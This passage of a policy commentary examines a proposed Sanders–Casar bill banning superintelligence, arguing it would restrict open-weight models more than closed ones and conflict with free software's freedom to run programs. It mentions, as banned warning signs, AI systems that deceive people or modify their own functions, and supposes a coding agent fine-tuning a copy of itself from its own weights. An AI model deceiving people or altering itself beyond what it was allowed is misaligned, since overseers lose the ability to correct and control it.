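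The ban would restrict open models more than closed ones. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities. Since anyone can modify published weights, a developer might break the law by releasing a model openly but comply by offering the same model as a service. The definition in Stan's account of the introduced bill omits that phrase and requires a system to outperform people, not just match them.

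A separate clause raises a similar difficulty. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with certain warning signs of superintelligence, including the ability to help design weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. A coding agent with access to its own weights and a training program can already fine-tune a copy of itself, at least clumsily. If the department counted that as self-modification, it could rule out many open-weight models but not closed ones, whose owners don't give them access to their own weights.

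Lawmakers could at least make clear when the rules apply to an open release. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, counted the release of an open-source system as deployment, according to the text on congress.wiki. If the Sanders–Casar bill adopted the same rule, it would require approval before anyone published the weights of an advanced model, which is the only point at which approval could have much effect. The planned department would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which is feasible only while the system is confined to a place like one company's data center, before thousands of people have downloaded a copy.

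The ban conflicts with free software principles more directly than SB 1047 did. That bill would have held developers responsible for certain releases, whereas the ban would forbid people to build or run certain programs at all, which violates freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. A free software supporter could accept that limit, as most people accept that nobody may own a nuclear weapon, but would then have to trust a federal department to decide which programs are that dangerous. Trump would appoint the department's first head if the bill passed before 2029.
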